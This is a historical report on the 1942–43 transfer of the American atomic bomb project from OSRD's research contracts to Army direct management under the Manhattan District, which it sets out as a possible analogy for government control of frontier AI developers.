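# The 1942 Transfer of the Uranium Project from OSRD to the Army, and What Would Bring a Similar Shift in Frontier AI

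## OSRD's research contracts and what an atomic bomb required

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War began in 1939 as a small advisory committee on uranium. From June 1941 it belonged to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that bought research by contract from universities and companies. Between the summer of 1942 and May 1943, the Army took it over through the Manhattan District, a new district of its Corps of Engineers. Historians and participants have given several reasons for the change. Those reasons bear on a current question about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. What would lead a government to stop contracting with such companies and start managing them?

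### How OSRD bought research

OSRD grew out of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington. At its first meeting, the committee decided to contract research out instead of doing it in its own laboratories. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, call this a radical move for its time, since the government had almost no experience paying outsiders for research. According to Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of OSRD, the original idea was to leave scientists at their own institutions, which suited both them and university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together.

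The committee could act without a request from the Army or Navy. But its authority covered only research, and it could not develop or procure what its contractors invented, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*. Bush lobbied for a stronger agency. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created OSRD on 28 June, placed it in the Executive Office of the President and put its director under Roosevelt's supervision. Bush recalled that nothing got done in Washington "unless you organized under the wing of the president" (quoted in the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*). He became OSRD's director, and the NDRC continued inside the new agency as an advisory body under James Conant, the president of Harvard.

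The limits of OSRD's legal authority are not entirely clear. Roosevelt gave it the task of "creating, developing, and improving" the means of warfare, but he let the director sign contracts only "for studies, experimental investigations, and reports" and wrote nothing about mass production. The Nuclear Museum, however, describes the agency as empowered to take on large engineering projects. The wording probably matters little, because Roosevelt could change what he had signed. *Executive Order 9219* (Roosevelt, 1942) extended to OSRD's war contracts the provisions of an earlier order meant to speed the war effort. The charter alone is therefore weak evidence that OSRD could not have built the bomb plants.

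A typical contract began in one of the NDRC's sections, small groups of civilian specialists who met with officers from the services. The section wrote a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The full committee voted on proposals every week and sent its recommendations to Bush, who made the decision; in urgent cases a section could go straight to him. This process could take less than a week. The contractor then received a letter of intent and usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. In August 1940 the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, and Baxter writes that work was going on at campuses from coast to coast by the start of the September term.

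OSRD's research contracts were deliberately loose. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date. OSRD did not tell it how to proceed, a policy Bush called "giving a man his head". OSRD paid the contractor's costs but no profit, and at first the NDRC added overhead at 50% of labour costs for universities and 100% for companies. The section and liaison officers from the Army and Navy supervised the work. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would earn an extension, so OSRD could drop a disappointing contractor by letting the contract expire.

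The uranium work, code-named S-1, went through a shorter chain. Bush took it out of the NDRC at the end of 1941, when he had decided on an all-out effort and thought the existing uranium section was badly organised for one. The physicist Henry Smyth, who sat on that section, describes the new procedure in the government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Conant and Lyman Briggs, the section's chairman, recommended scientific contracts to Bush after talking to three "program chiefs": Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey. A separate Planning Board under Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer at Standard Oil, recommended engineering contracts. From June 1942 these six men formed an S-1 Executive Committee, which settled its recommendations by majority vote. Bush usually followed them, but only he could commit OSRD's money.

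By early February 1942, OSRD had ten uranium contracts with twelve institutions, worth a little over $1 million. Gross and Sampat put the final total at more than 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth $19 million. The Department of Energy gives $14.6 million, but it counts appropriations rather than the value of contracts, so the figures need not conflict. OSRD's whole budget was $39.6 million in fiscal year 1941–42 and $142.5 million in the next.

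For most weapons, OSRD's job ended once it had a tested device. An Engineering and Transition Office then found a manufacturer to make enough units for a field trial, which might mean one radar set or several thousand rockets. If the trial went well, the Army or Navy placed the large orders and paid for them. This division reflected Bush's view that "research and procurement are incompatible," as he told a House committee in January 1945 in testimony quoted by Baxter. He argued that a procurement office has to turn out standard weapons on schedule, and every new idea upsets the schedule. He was criticizing the services for putting their research under their production departments, but the argument applies equally to a research agency that runs factories. OSRD did not follow the principle strictly, and its main rocket contractor, the California Institute of Technology, ended up producing rocket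 motors by the thousand.

### What the bomb needed

A fission bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a critical size, the reaction grows fast enough to explode. The isotope uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate the two. The other candidate was plutonium, a recently discovered element that hardly occurs in nature and that reactors make from uranium-238.

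In November 1941 nobody knew precisely how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), chaired by Compton, put the mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms. The range was so wide because the critical radius depends on how far a neutron travels before a nucleus captures it, and this distance was poorly known. Mass rises with the cube of the radius, so a modest error in the radius becomes a large error in the mass. Better measurements required a fair quantity of separated uranium-235, and none was available. In June 1942 Bush and Conant told Roosevelt that "a number of kilograms" of either uranium-235 or plutonium would explode with the force of several thousand tons of TNT.

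Producing those kilograms was the main industrial problem. In a memorandum of 14 May 1942 Conant listed five methods that he thought about equally likely to succeed, and he liked to describe them as horses in a race. (Some accounts have four, because Compton, for one, treated the last two as a single method.)

- A centrifuge spins uranium in the form of a gas at very high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235.
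- Gaseous diffusion pumps the same gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through a little more often; the gain at each barrier is tiny, and a plant has to repeat the step thousands of times.
- Electromagnetic separation gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so that collectors can catch the two isotopes in different places.
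- A graphite pile is a reactor of uranium lumps set in blocks of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons down, which keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate, and some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract.
- A heavy-water pile makes plutonium in the same way but slows the neutrons with heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind.

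Each method had a serious unsolved problem. Diffusion lacked a good barrier, and the group working on it at Columbia University had not produced any uranium-235 by November 1942, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The heavy-water pile needed enormous amounts of heavy water, which was so scarce that Conant and Bush discussed a stock of 165 litres in England. Lawrence's electromagnetic method at Berkeley was further along, but in February 1942 Conant was still waiting to see whether it could produce "grams per day". At ten grams a day, producing ten kilograms for a bomb would take more than two and a half years. The first graphite pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Compton's laboratory in Chicago started up in December 1942, would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one weapon, according to Gross and Sampat.

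This made the bomb an awkward fit for OSRD's usual sequence. For a radar set, the laboratory built a working model, the services tested it, and factories then produced it. But nobody could build a working model of the bomb until a factory had been built and run for months or years to make the explosive. OSRD normally handed over a project once it had a tested device, and for the bomb the most expensive part of the job came before that point. Conant nevertheless judged all five methods about ready for pilot plants, and he feared that dropping any of them might cause a serious delay when the Germans could already be ahead.

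### Who directs, who pays and who does the work

"Contract" can refer to who directs the work, who pays for it, or who carries it out, and the 1942 transfer mostly changed who directed it. The government was paying for the uranium research before the Army arrived and went on paying afterwards. Universities and companies did the research before the transfer and, for the most part, after it, since the Army replaced OSRD's running contracts with its own. So it is misleading to say that contracting failed and the government stepped in.

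Even among the university contracts that OSRD funded, the share of the work done by the university itself varied widely. At the University of Nebraska, a faculty member working in his usual field prepared arsenic compounds for chemical warfare. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the centre of radar research, had a director from the University of Rochester and, by the end of the war, one MIT professor on its steering committee. Johns Hopkins University supplied only space and management for a laboratory at Silver Spring, Maryland.

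The table sets out three arrangements that recur in the history.

| Arrangement | Who directs | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The government states the problem; the contractor chooses the method and manages its own staff | Government | University or company |
| Operating contractor | The government sets the programme, sites, security rules and spending | Government | University or company, in a plant or laboratory the government owns |
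| Government laboratory | The government, down to daily management | Government | Government employees |

From here on, *direct management* means that a government body sets the programme, the sites, the security rules and the spending, whoever does the work. An operating contractor works under direct management just as a government laboratory does. A company under direct management can keep its shareholders and employees, but it no longer decides what it works on or where.

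The line between a research contract and direct management is not perfectly sharp, and S-1 had begun to cross it before the Army came in. By the spring of 1942, OSRD was already deciding the programme and some of the sites, and claiming rights to inventions. Smyth writes that the reorganisation of December 1941 put seven men in charge of the work. In January 1942 one of them, Compton, decided to gather his part of it in Chicago, and the groups at Columbia and Princeton moved there that spring. OSRD's early uranium contracts let the contractor keep the rights to inventions, but once a weapon looked possible, the agency switched to a form under which the government presumed title.

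The people directing the uranium project were largely the people doing the work. Compton, Lawrence and Urey ran research at universities that held uranium contracts, and from June 1942 all three voted on who should get such contracts. OSRD's system thus gave the contractors' own scientists a large share in directing the project. A shift to direct management could take that share away without changing the laboratory work, and the loss would not show up in the number of contracts or the dollars spent.

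Frontier AI developers choose their own programmes and sites, and they raise most of their money from investors and customers. A government that wanted to manage them directly would therefore have to acquire a power of direction that the US government already partly held over the uranium project in 1942, and perhaps take over the funding as well. The comparison depends on what OSRD could not do for the bomb through research contracts, and on whether a government that deals with AI developers by contract will run into the same obstacle.

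## How control passed from OSRD to the Army, October 1941 to May 1943

The Army took over the bomb project from OSRD in stages. Roosevelt approved a role for the Army in October 1941, Army engineers started work in June 1942, and the last research contracts moved to the Army in the spring of 1943. For most of the final year, the two organisations ran the project together. The table lists the main decisions and the powers each side held after them.

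| Date | Decision | Who held which power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves Army involvement and limits policy to a few officials | Roosevelt and those officials set policy; Bush runs the research |
| 16 December 1941 | Bush says the Army should take over at full-scale construction; his plans win approval | OSRD does the research, the engineering plans and the pilot plants |
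| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt receives and approves the report of 13 June | The Army has engineering, procurement and sites; OSRD has university research and pilot-plant studies |
| 17 September 1942 | Stimson appoints Groves | Groves commands all the Army's work on the bomb |
| 23 September 1942 | Senior officials create the Military Policy Committee | The committee, under Bush, sets policy for the whole project; Groves carries it out |
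| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | The Army builds them; OSRD still holds the research contracts |
| 1 May 1943 | The Army takes over the research contracts | The Army controls the whole project; Bush and Conant stay on the policy committee |

### Bush plans a handover

When Bush took charge of uranium research in 1940, he dropped the Army and Navy representatives from the uranium committee, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. On 9 October 1941 he met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace to discuss a British report on whether a fission bomb was possible. Roosevelt approved Army involvement that day, the Atomic Archive reports. He also restricted policy questions to himself, Bush, Conant, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's Chief of Staff, General George Marshall. They became known as the Top Policy Group.

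How much Roosevelt decided in October is unclear. According to Cameron Reed, a physicist who has studied the project's surviving documents, the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, place the fundamental decision to proceed at the October meeting. Bush seems to have felt less sure of his instructions. In late November he gave Roosevelt the National Academy of Sciences report on uranium bombs. His cover letter, published by the National Security Archive, said that he was forming an engineering group to study "plans for possible production", but would wait for orders before any step "which would commit us to any specific program". That promise concerned the "long-range aspects" of the subject, so he may have been thinking more of postwar policy than of production plants. The safest reading is that Roosevelt let Bush prepare for production and bring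 in the Army, but had not yet ordered construction.

The timing of a handover came up on 16 December 1941, nine days after Pearl Harbor, when Bush explained his reorganisation of the uranium work to the Top Policy Group. Wallace, Stimson and a guest from the Budget Bureau were present, but General Marshall and Conant were absent. According to Bush's later memorandum to Conant, quoted by Smyth, the group wanted OSRD to press on with the physics, the engineering plans and particularly "the construction of pilot plants", which Bush thought would cost four or five million dollars. The Army, according to the memorandum, should take over when full-scale construction started. Bush also suggested that the Army assign a technically trained officer to get to know the problem. The group approved his plans.

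This fits badly with Smyth's account of the civilian Planning Board, which Bush had just set up under Murphree. Smyth describes the board's responsibilities as including the construction of "full-size production plants" as well as pilot plants. Bush may not yet have settled the boundary between OSRD's work and the Army's. More likely he wanted the board to have designs ready for somebody else to build, since he told its members to make sure "that we have plans on which to proceed with the next step".

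The date of Roosevelt's best-known written approval from this period is uncertain. In a short handwritten note that begins "V.B. OK", he returned a document to Bush and advised him to keep it in his safe. Historians usually date the note to 19 January 1942, which makes it a reply to the report Bush had delivered in November, and the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* treats it as a tentative go-ahead. Reed points out that the month could be "Jan" or "Jun". The National Archives microfilm supports the June reading, because the note comes straight after a letter from Bush dated 17 June 1942, and Roosevelt sometimes answered within two days. However, Roosevelt had already written "OK" on the June letter itself, and it is hard to see why he would have sent a separate note. Reed thinks one can make a convincing case for either date.

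Bush's correspondence suggests that Roosevelt wrote the note in January rather than June. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), dated 9 March, Bush reminded the president that "You returned to me the previous reports" for safekeeping, and he offered to keep the new one too. The two men therefore had a routine for storing reports by March, and Roosevelt would have had little reason to suggest it as a new idea in June. The date matters little, because the note gave no new power to OSRD or the Army in either month. A June date would remove the best-known written evidence that Roosevelt approved the November report, but it would not change what is known about the October meeting or the December plans.

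Bush also made his plainest proposal for a handover in the March letter. He expected to choose the most promising methods and start production plants "by next summer", and he wrote that "the whole matter should be turned over to the War Department" at that time. Smyth summarises this as a suggestion that the Army come in during the summer of 1942 to build full-scale plants, which is narrower than Bush's proposal because "the whole matter" would have included the research. Roosevelt approved something closer to Smyth's version in June, and the Army took over the research almost a year later.

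OSRD was meanwhile buying materials and buildings as well as research. An appendix to the March letter lists 26 contracts totalling about $2.6 million. The largest is $400,000 for 30 tons of metal, presumably uranium, from Metal Hydrides, and another is $250,000 to the Standard Oil Development Company for a pilot-plant building. The Army began to take part in S-1 meetings that month, by arrangement with Bush. General Marshall told Major General Wilhelm Styer, a senior officer in the Army's supply organisation, to follow the programme for him.

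### The division of work in June 1942

On 13 June 1942 Bush and Conant sent Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall a plan to expand the project. All three approved it, and Bush forwarded it on 17 June to Roosevelt, who initialed it. According to Reed, the plan provided $85 million for a centrifuge plant, an electromagnetic plant, a pilot plant for gaseous diffusion, a heavy-water plant, a reactor and more basic physics.

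The approval was more cautious than that list suggests. Bush, Conant and Styer warned in the report that a fast programme would take scientists and scarce materials away from other war work. They advised starting at once on the parts that interfered least with that work and delaying the rest until the conflicts were resolved.

Under the approved plan, the Army took process development, engineering design, the procurement of materials and the choice of sites. OSRD kept university research and the pilot-plant studies of the centrifuge, gaseous-diffusion and electromagnetic methods. The proposed budget for 1943 was split the same way, with $54 million for the Army's functions and about $30 million for S-1. The Atomic Archive credits Bush with negotiating this arrangement between OSRD and the Army. It adds that an Army officer was to command the whole project, but nobody did so that summer.

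The new S-1 Executive Committee took charge of OSRD's share of the project. The Department of Energy says that Bush authorised the committee on 19 June, while the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* dates it to 25 June. The Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) also puts a planning meeting between the Army and OSRD on 25 June, so the later date may be when the committee first met. The Planning Board's civilian engineers had been preparing for production since December. The Army took over the board's procurement and engineering work during the summer, months before it took over the laboratories, and the board became inactive.

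### Colonel Marshall's summer

The first Army officer assigned to the project was Colonel James Marshall, who ran military construction in most of New York State and half of Pennsylvania. On 18 June the Chief of Engineers told him to form a new district for the atomic work. Marshall did not want an office in Washington, so he put his headquarters in New York City and named the district after Manhattan. The district officially came into existence on 13 August.

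Marshall recalled in 1965, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Colonel James C. Marshall's Interview*, that his first task was to find money for OSRD. Styer told him that OSRD's uranium contracts would run out on 30 June and that he must get at least $15 million before he left Washington. Marshall learned that the White House had no money for such a project, and went to the Chief of Engineers, Eugene Reybold, with orders that Reybold was not to ask any questions. Reybold telephoned General Brehon Somervell, the head of the Army's supply organisation, and told him that a crazy man was sitting at his desk. Somervell told Reybold to hand over the money. Nobody in Reybold's office had authority to sign a cheque above $5 million, so a first lieutenant from the Finance Department signed one for $15 million, and Marshall walked over to OSRD with it.

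Marshall told this story twenty-three years later and got some of the surrounding details wrong. He thought the Carnegie Foundation financed OSRD, and he remembered the bomb in the June plan as equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, when the plan's figure was several thousand. But he had kept a journal, and the sum is close to the $14.6 million that the Department of Energy gives for all uranium appropriations under OSRD. If he was right about the cheque, the Army was paying for OSRD's research ten months before it took over the contracts, while Bush and his committee still decided how to spend the money.

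Marshall's place in the chain of command was muddled from the start. His written orders had him reporting to Reybold, but Styer told him to report to Styer's own office and to tell Reybold nothing. His spoken orders were to get the S-1 committee its money and work out where the plants should go. Within a week or two, Styer also brought in Leslie Groves, a colonel in Reybold's office, to deal with Bush, Stimson and the others in Washington. Marshall asked whether Groves was now his boss and was told he was not, but he never saw written orders about it. By Marshall's account, Groves was an unofficial go-between from about the end of June, though most accounts date his involvement from September.

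Little was built that summer, which the Atomic Archive attributes largely to caution. Marshall, like most Army officers, knew no nuclear physics, and he delayed buying an excellent site in Tennessee for further study while the scientists pressed him to buy it at once. By his own account he disliked being put to work with "a bunch of long-haired scientists", and he did not expect the bomb to succeed.

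He remembered the delay over the site differently. The scientists wanted all four plants in one place and told him to keep them about four miles apart, then later said nine because someone had left out a factor of two. DuPont, the chemical company the Army brought in for the plutonium work, did not want to put a reactor on that site. He gave no dates for these changes, so they may not account for the delay in the summer of 1942. But the doubts about safety were real, and by December the project's leaders were telling Roosevelt that the plutonium plant might have to go somewhere more isolated to protect people living nearby. They still wanted the Tennessee land for the other two processes, so buying it early would probably have done no harm.

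Even a bolder colonel would have had trouble, because the June division gave the Army the choice of sites while OSRD's scientists had most of the knowledge about what the plants needed. According to the Atomic Archive, there was no mechanism for settling disagreements between S-1 and the military, and the poor coordination also hampered attempts to get a higher priority for materials.

### Groves and the Military Policy Committee

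On 17 September 1942 Stimson put Groves in complete charge of the Army's work on the bomb. Groves had overseen construction of the Pentagon, and the Army made him a brigadier general six days later. Within two days of his appointment he had moved to get the Tennessee site and had obtained a higher priority rating, according to the Atomic Archive. He also moved the district's headquarters to Washington. Marshall stayed on under Groves and, by his own count, spent fourteen months on the project in all.

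Groves's appointment did not cover OSRD's half of the project. On 23 September Stimson, General Marshall, Bush, Conant, Somervell, Styer and Groves met to decide who would oversee the whole project. They set up a Military Policy Committee with Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, Styer for the Army and Rear Admiral William Purnell for the Navy. Groves sat with the committee as its executive officer and carried out its decisions. The committee was responsible for materials, research and development, production, strategy and tactics, and it reported to the Top Policy Group. OSRD's research now came under this committee of two officers and a civilian chairman.

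The committee also needed the approval of the Joint New Weapons Committee, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had created. Bush and Purnell were two of its three members.

Sources disagree on whether Groves was a full member of the committee. Smyth does not list him as a member, but the committee's own report that December lists him with the others. The confusion may have arisen because Stimson first named Groves as the Army's member and then changed the name to Styer later the same day, according to an account from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants.

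Sources also disagree about whose idea the committee was. The Atomic Archive credits Bush, with help from Stimson's authority. *Groves takes command*, a later article, says Groves persuaded the others to form it. The committee suited both men because it gave Bush a say over the Army's work, which he had not had under the June division, and gave Groves only one small group to answer to. Groves spent little time discussing it. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled telling his superiors that if they were through talking, he wanted to get to Oak Ridge.

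### Joint control and the last research contracts

Smyth calls the period up to the end of April 1943 one of joint control by OSRD and the Army, with the Army's role growing as the industrial work got under way. The S-1 Executive Committee still met about once a month, now usually with Groves and Colonel Marshall present. It now advised Groves as well as Bush, and both usually took its advice.

Both organisations took part in choosing the production methods that autumn. On 18 November Groves appointed a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT who had sat on OSRD's Planning Board. Its other active members were three men from DuPont. The committee toured the laboratories in the last two weeks of November and ranked gaseous diffusion first. It recommended only a small electromagnetic plant because it doubted that Lawrence could produce enough uranium-235 to matter in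 the war. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to start designing and building piles, a day before the experimental pile in Chicago first ran and eight days before the S-1 Executive Committee met to consider the review.

The scientists could still change the result. At the S-1 meeting on 9 December, Conant objected to the small electromagnetic plant. The diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until all of it was running, and he thought Lawrence's electromagnetic method might, if all went well, produce enough for a bomb in 1944. The committee also spent that afternoon reviewing Groves's draft of the report that Bush was to send to Roosevelt. The next day Conant and the Lewis committee settled on a plant of intermediate size, and this compromise went into the draft before it reached Bush.

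Bush signed the final version, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive), for the Military Policy Committee on 15 December. It proposed full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, a smaller electromagnetic plant, and heavy-water plants, and it cut the centrifuge back to limited research. The committee hoped to have bombs in the first half of 1945. Since June, the estimated amount of explosive material in a bomb had risen from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25, which was one reason for a much larger budget.

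The recommendations on contracts did the most to settle who controlled the project. The committee asked Roosevelt to let the Chief of Engineers sign contracts for more money than he had in hand, with Congress to supply the rest later. It also asked Roosevelt to let him promise contractors that the government would bear any loss or damage arising from the work. It did not ask for these powers for OSRD. According to the report, the Corps of Engineers already ran many phases of development and would run all production.

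Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall approved the report, and Roosevelt approved it on 28 December. The Department of Energy says he approved $500 million. The report and Bush's covering letter both give $400 million: $85 million already available from the Army's construction funds and $315 million still to come. The $400 million figure is the better guide to what Roosevelt saw.

According to the Department of Energy, OSRD's role had ended, for practical purposes, by 1 May 1943. Smyth gives the same date for the transfer of the research contracts. Some accounts treat December 1942 as the end of the transfer, but the Department of Energy writes only that by then it was "possible to transfer the entire responsibility" to the Manhattan District. Bush's covering letter of 16 December supports the later date, since he told Roosevelt that the work was going ahead in both the War Department and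 OSRD (National Security Archive, 1942).

The National Archives gives a third date, 31 March 1943, for when the Army took over the contracts. It does not explain the difference, but one date may mark an agreement and another the day it took effect. This report uses 1 May as the end of OSRD's control because Smyth, who gives that date, was a consultant to the S-1 Executive Committee at the time, and the Department of Energy agrees with him.

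OSRD later signed a few more contracts, on subjects where the Manhattan District wanted to hide its interest. The S-1 Executive Committee met for the last time on 10 and 11 September 1943, though nobody formally dissolved it.

Bush no longer had uranium contracts to sign, but he still chaired the Military Policy Committee. Compton, Lawrence and Urey still ran their research programmes, though they no longer had contracts to vote on as members of the S-1 committee. Groves coordinated the research by meeting them and the other heads of the main programmes, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the new bomb laboratory in New Mexico. In July 1943 Groves formally asked Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman to be his scientific advisers, which they had been informally for some time.

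## The case that the plants were too large for a research agency

The official histories explain the transfer mainly by a change in the work. By the middle of 1942 the uranium project needed factories, and the Corps of Engineers built things while OSRD bought research. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), published by the Department of Energy, the decision to plan for production led directly to the Army's involvement, and the Corps was the logical choice because of its construction experience. The Department of Energy's page on OSRD describes the same sequence, drawing on Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World, 1939-1946* (1962) and on Vincent Jones's history of the Army's part in the project, published by the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985). According to Jones's book, the Manhattan District began with mostly the jobs any builder does before work begins: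 finding a firm to design and manage construction, obtaining funds and a priority rating, buying materials and choosing a site.

### How the estimates grew

| Date | Whose figure | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | $50–100 million | Separating enough uranium-235 |
| December 1941 | Bush | $4–5 million | Physics, engineering plans and pilot plants |
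| February 1942 | Conant | $10–17 million | OSRD research on five methods to the end of the year |
| May 1942 | Conant | $500 million | Taking all five methods to production |
| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | $85 million | The plants and research in the plan Roosevelt approved |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | $400 million | Three methods, heavy water, materials and operating costs |
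| Final spending | OSRD | $14.6 million | Uranium work under OSRD |
| Final spending | Manhattan District | $2.2 billion | Plants, towns, operation and research |

Conant's May 1942 estimate was 100 to 125 times what Bush had expected OSRD's share to cost five months earlier, and more than twelve times OSRD's entire budget for the fiscal year then ending. The December 1942 figure of $400 million was nearly three times OSRD's budget for 1942–43.

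Sums like these were much less unusual for the Army. Groves recalls in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), that when he was offered the job in September 1942, nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million. That was more than almost any single job he oversaw, but much less than the Army spent on construction in a normal week. The figure is oddly low given Conant's estimate in May, but Groves's superiors may have been thinking only of the $85 million in the June plan. They also told him that the basic research was finished and that he just had to build some plants and organise people to run them.

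The Manhattan District eventually spent about 150 times as much as OSRD did on uranium, but that ratio is poor evidence for why the transfer happened. The District's $2.2 billion includes university research as well as construction. OSRD's total is small in part because the Army took over its contracts in 1943, so the ratio is partly a result of the transfer. Groves also wrote that when the Corps started work, no one imagined spending billions.

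Only the early cost estimates could have influenced Bush when he proposed in December 1941 that the Army take over at full-scale construction. He had the figure of $50–100 million from Compton's committee, and Conant's $500 million estimate came five months later. Even $50 million was more than OSRD's whole budget that year, so the argument from size does not depend on the later totals, although without them the gap is much smaller than 150 to 1.

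### Why one plant was not enough

Much of the growth came from not knowing which method would work. In February 1942 Conant wanted to push all five until July, hoping that a leader would emerge. By May Bush had decided that planning for production could not wait, and he told Conant to get recommendations on every approach, regardless of cost. On 23 May the heads of the uranium programme recommended taking all four methods (they counted the two kinds of pile as one) to the pilot-plant stage and to full production planning. Gosling says they did so because they could not pick a front-runner.

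Suppose that each method had an even chance of working in time, independently of the others. Building one plant would give a 50% chance of success, while building three would give an 87.5% chance of at least one working in time, at perhaps three times the cost. Whether the extra chance was worth the money depended on the value of a bomb, and Conant saw the problem in much this way. Smyth reports that Conant asked whether atomic bombs would be decisive or would merely supplement other weapons. If they were decisive, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend on them, but in May 1942 nobody knew how effective they would be.

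In June, Bush and his colleagues had hoped to cut the four methods to one or two within six months. By December they had dropped only the centrifuge. Westinghouse's trial machine kept breaking down from vibration, and a plant would have needed tens of thousands of such machines. In a report that month, since published by the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee advised that it was not safe to go below three methods.

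The sizes of the proposed plants show how much this insurance cost. Warren Lewis's review committee assumed that the country needed about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 a month, or 15 kilograms of plutonium. It recommended a $150 million diffusion plant that would make about 1 kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or 30 a month, and $100 million worth of piles that would make 600 grams of plutonium a day, or 18 kilograms a month. (The report's summary lists the piles' output as 1 kilogram a day for the same price.) Either plant alone would have made about a fifth more than the assumed requirement. If the committee had known that the piles would work, it could have saved the $150 million.

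The electromagnetic method had a different problem, the number of separating cells it needed. At the performance Lawrence had reached, the committee thought a plant making a kilogram a day would need at least 22,000. It priced a pilot plant of 110 cells at about $10 million. At the same price per cell, the full plant would have cost about $2 billion. This calculation is crude, because cells would presumably have become cheaper in large numbers, but it helps explain why Lewis and his colleagues wanted each cell to produce about five times as much before they would reconsider a large plant.

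Uncertainty about the bomb also raised the cost. The Military Policy Committee now believed that a bomb of 5–10 kilograms, the size assumed in June, would not explode at all, and that a good one needed about 25. The larger bomb would yield roughly 12,500 tons of TNT, against 5,000 for one of 10 kilograms, but the committee thought the smaller explosion was already big enough for its military purpose. It wanted one powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others. If each bomb needed more than twice as much material, the plants would have to more than double their output to deliver bombs at the same rate.

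Pilot plants would have settled some of these doubts, but the project's leaders thought they had no time to wait for them. On 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee decided to take diffusion, the pile and the electromagnetic method straight to full scale, and the S-1 Executive Committee agreed two days later. A ten-stage diffusion plant was already under construction and due in mid-1943, but the committee did not intend to wait for it before designing and building the full 4,600-unit plant. Gosling writes that skipping pilot plants broke with normal manufacturing practice and later caused repeated shutdowns and endless troubleshooting.

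The overlap between pilot work and construction supports the case better than the dollar totals do. Bush's plan of December 1941 assumed that OSRD would finish the pilot plants before the Army built the full-scale ones. The division of work in June 1942 still gave OSRD the pilot-plant studies for the three separation methods. But because construction started before the pilot results were in, there was no longer a period when OSRD could lead the engineering by itself. The plant designers, who now worked for the Army, needed the laboratories' results as they came in.

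### What the Corps of Engineers already had

The Army could buy land on the scale the plants required. By December 1942 it was acquiring a site west of Knoxville, Tennessee, where it had begun putting up administrative buildings. It was also acquiring a site in New Mexico for the bomb laboratory and was about to procure another for manufacturing. Jones has chapters on land acquisition, electric power, transport and the towns the District built for its workers. OSRD had little reason to learn how to do such work, because its policy was to leave scientists at their own institutions.

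The Army also had money that Congress had already voted. The first $85 million came from construction funds controlled by the Chief of Engineers. In an interview with the writer Stephane Groueff, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that some early money came from a surplus in construction funds and some from a fund for speeding up military procurement under Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. The leaders of the congressional committee agreed to this use of the money and told the other members not to ask questions.

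Groves also recalled asking a committee for a large reserve for Army construction. The chairman offered an extra billion dollars, on the grounds that Groves would not spend it unless he had to. Groves thought a lot of the District's first money had come indirectly from that surplus, but said he did not know. The $85 million is well documented, so the case does not depend on this story.

The Army also had the people for the job. In a pamphlet on its own history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers stresses the value of having a construction organisation that it could mobilise quickly in wartime. Its Tulsa district reached a staff of 3,250 in 1942. Early that year, when Japan threatened the Pacific route to Australia, the Corps' Honolulu office used American construction firms in the area to develop a new chain of airfields. The bomb project needed similar work, which was mostly to find capable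 companies, give them a site and keep the work moving.

Groves thought that training mattered as much as numbers. He said most Army officers had learned to scrutinise a $100 expense, while Engineer officers worked on rivers and harbours, where an idle dredge might cost $1,000 a day and somebody had to decide at once what to do with it. He remembered a designer who was holding up the plans for a depot because a new layout would save $30,000. Groves pointed out that the delay had already cost $50,000 and was adding about $5,000 a day, and the designer gave him the plans.

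In this account, a successful general explains why he was the right man for the job, so it may be biased in his favor. Colonel Marshall, the project's first district engineer, was also an engineer officer, but he put off buying the Tennessee site for most of the summer of 1942. The Corps had the means to build quickly but did not do so under him.

### Whether OSRD could have built the plants

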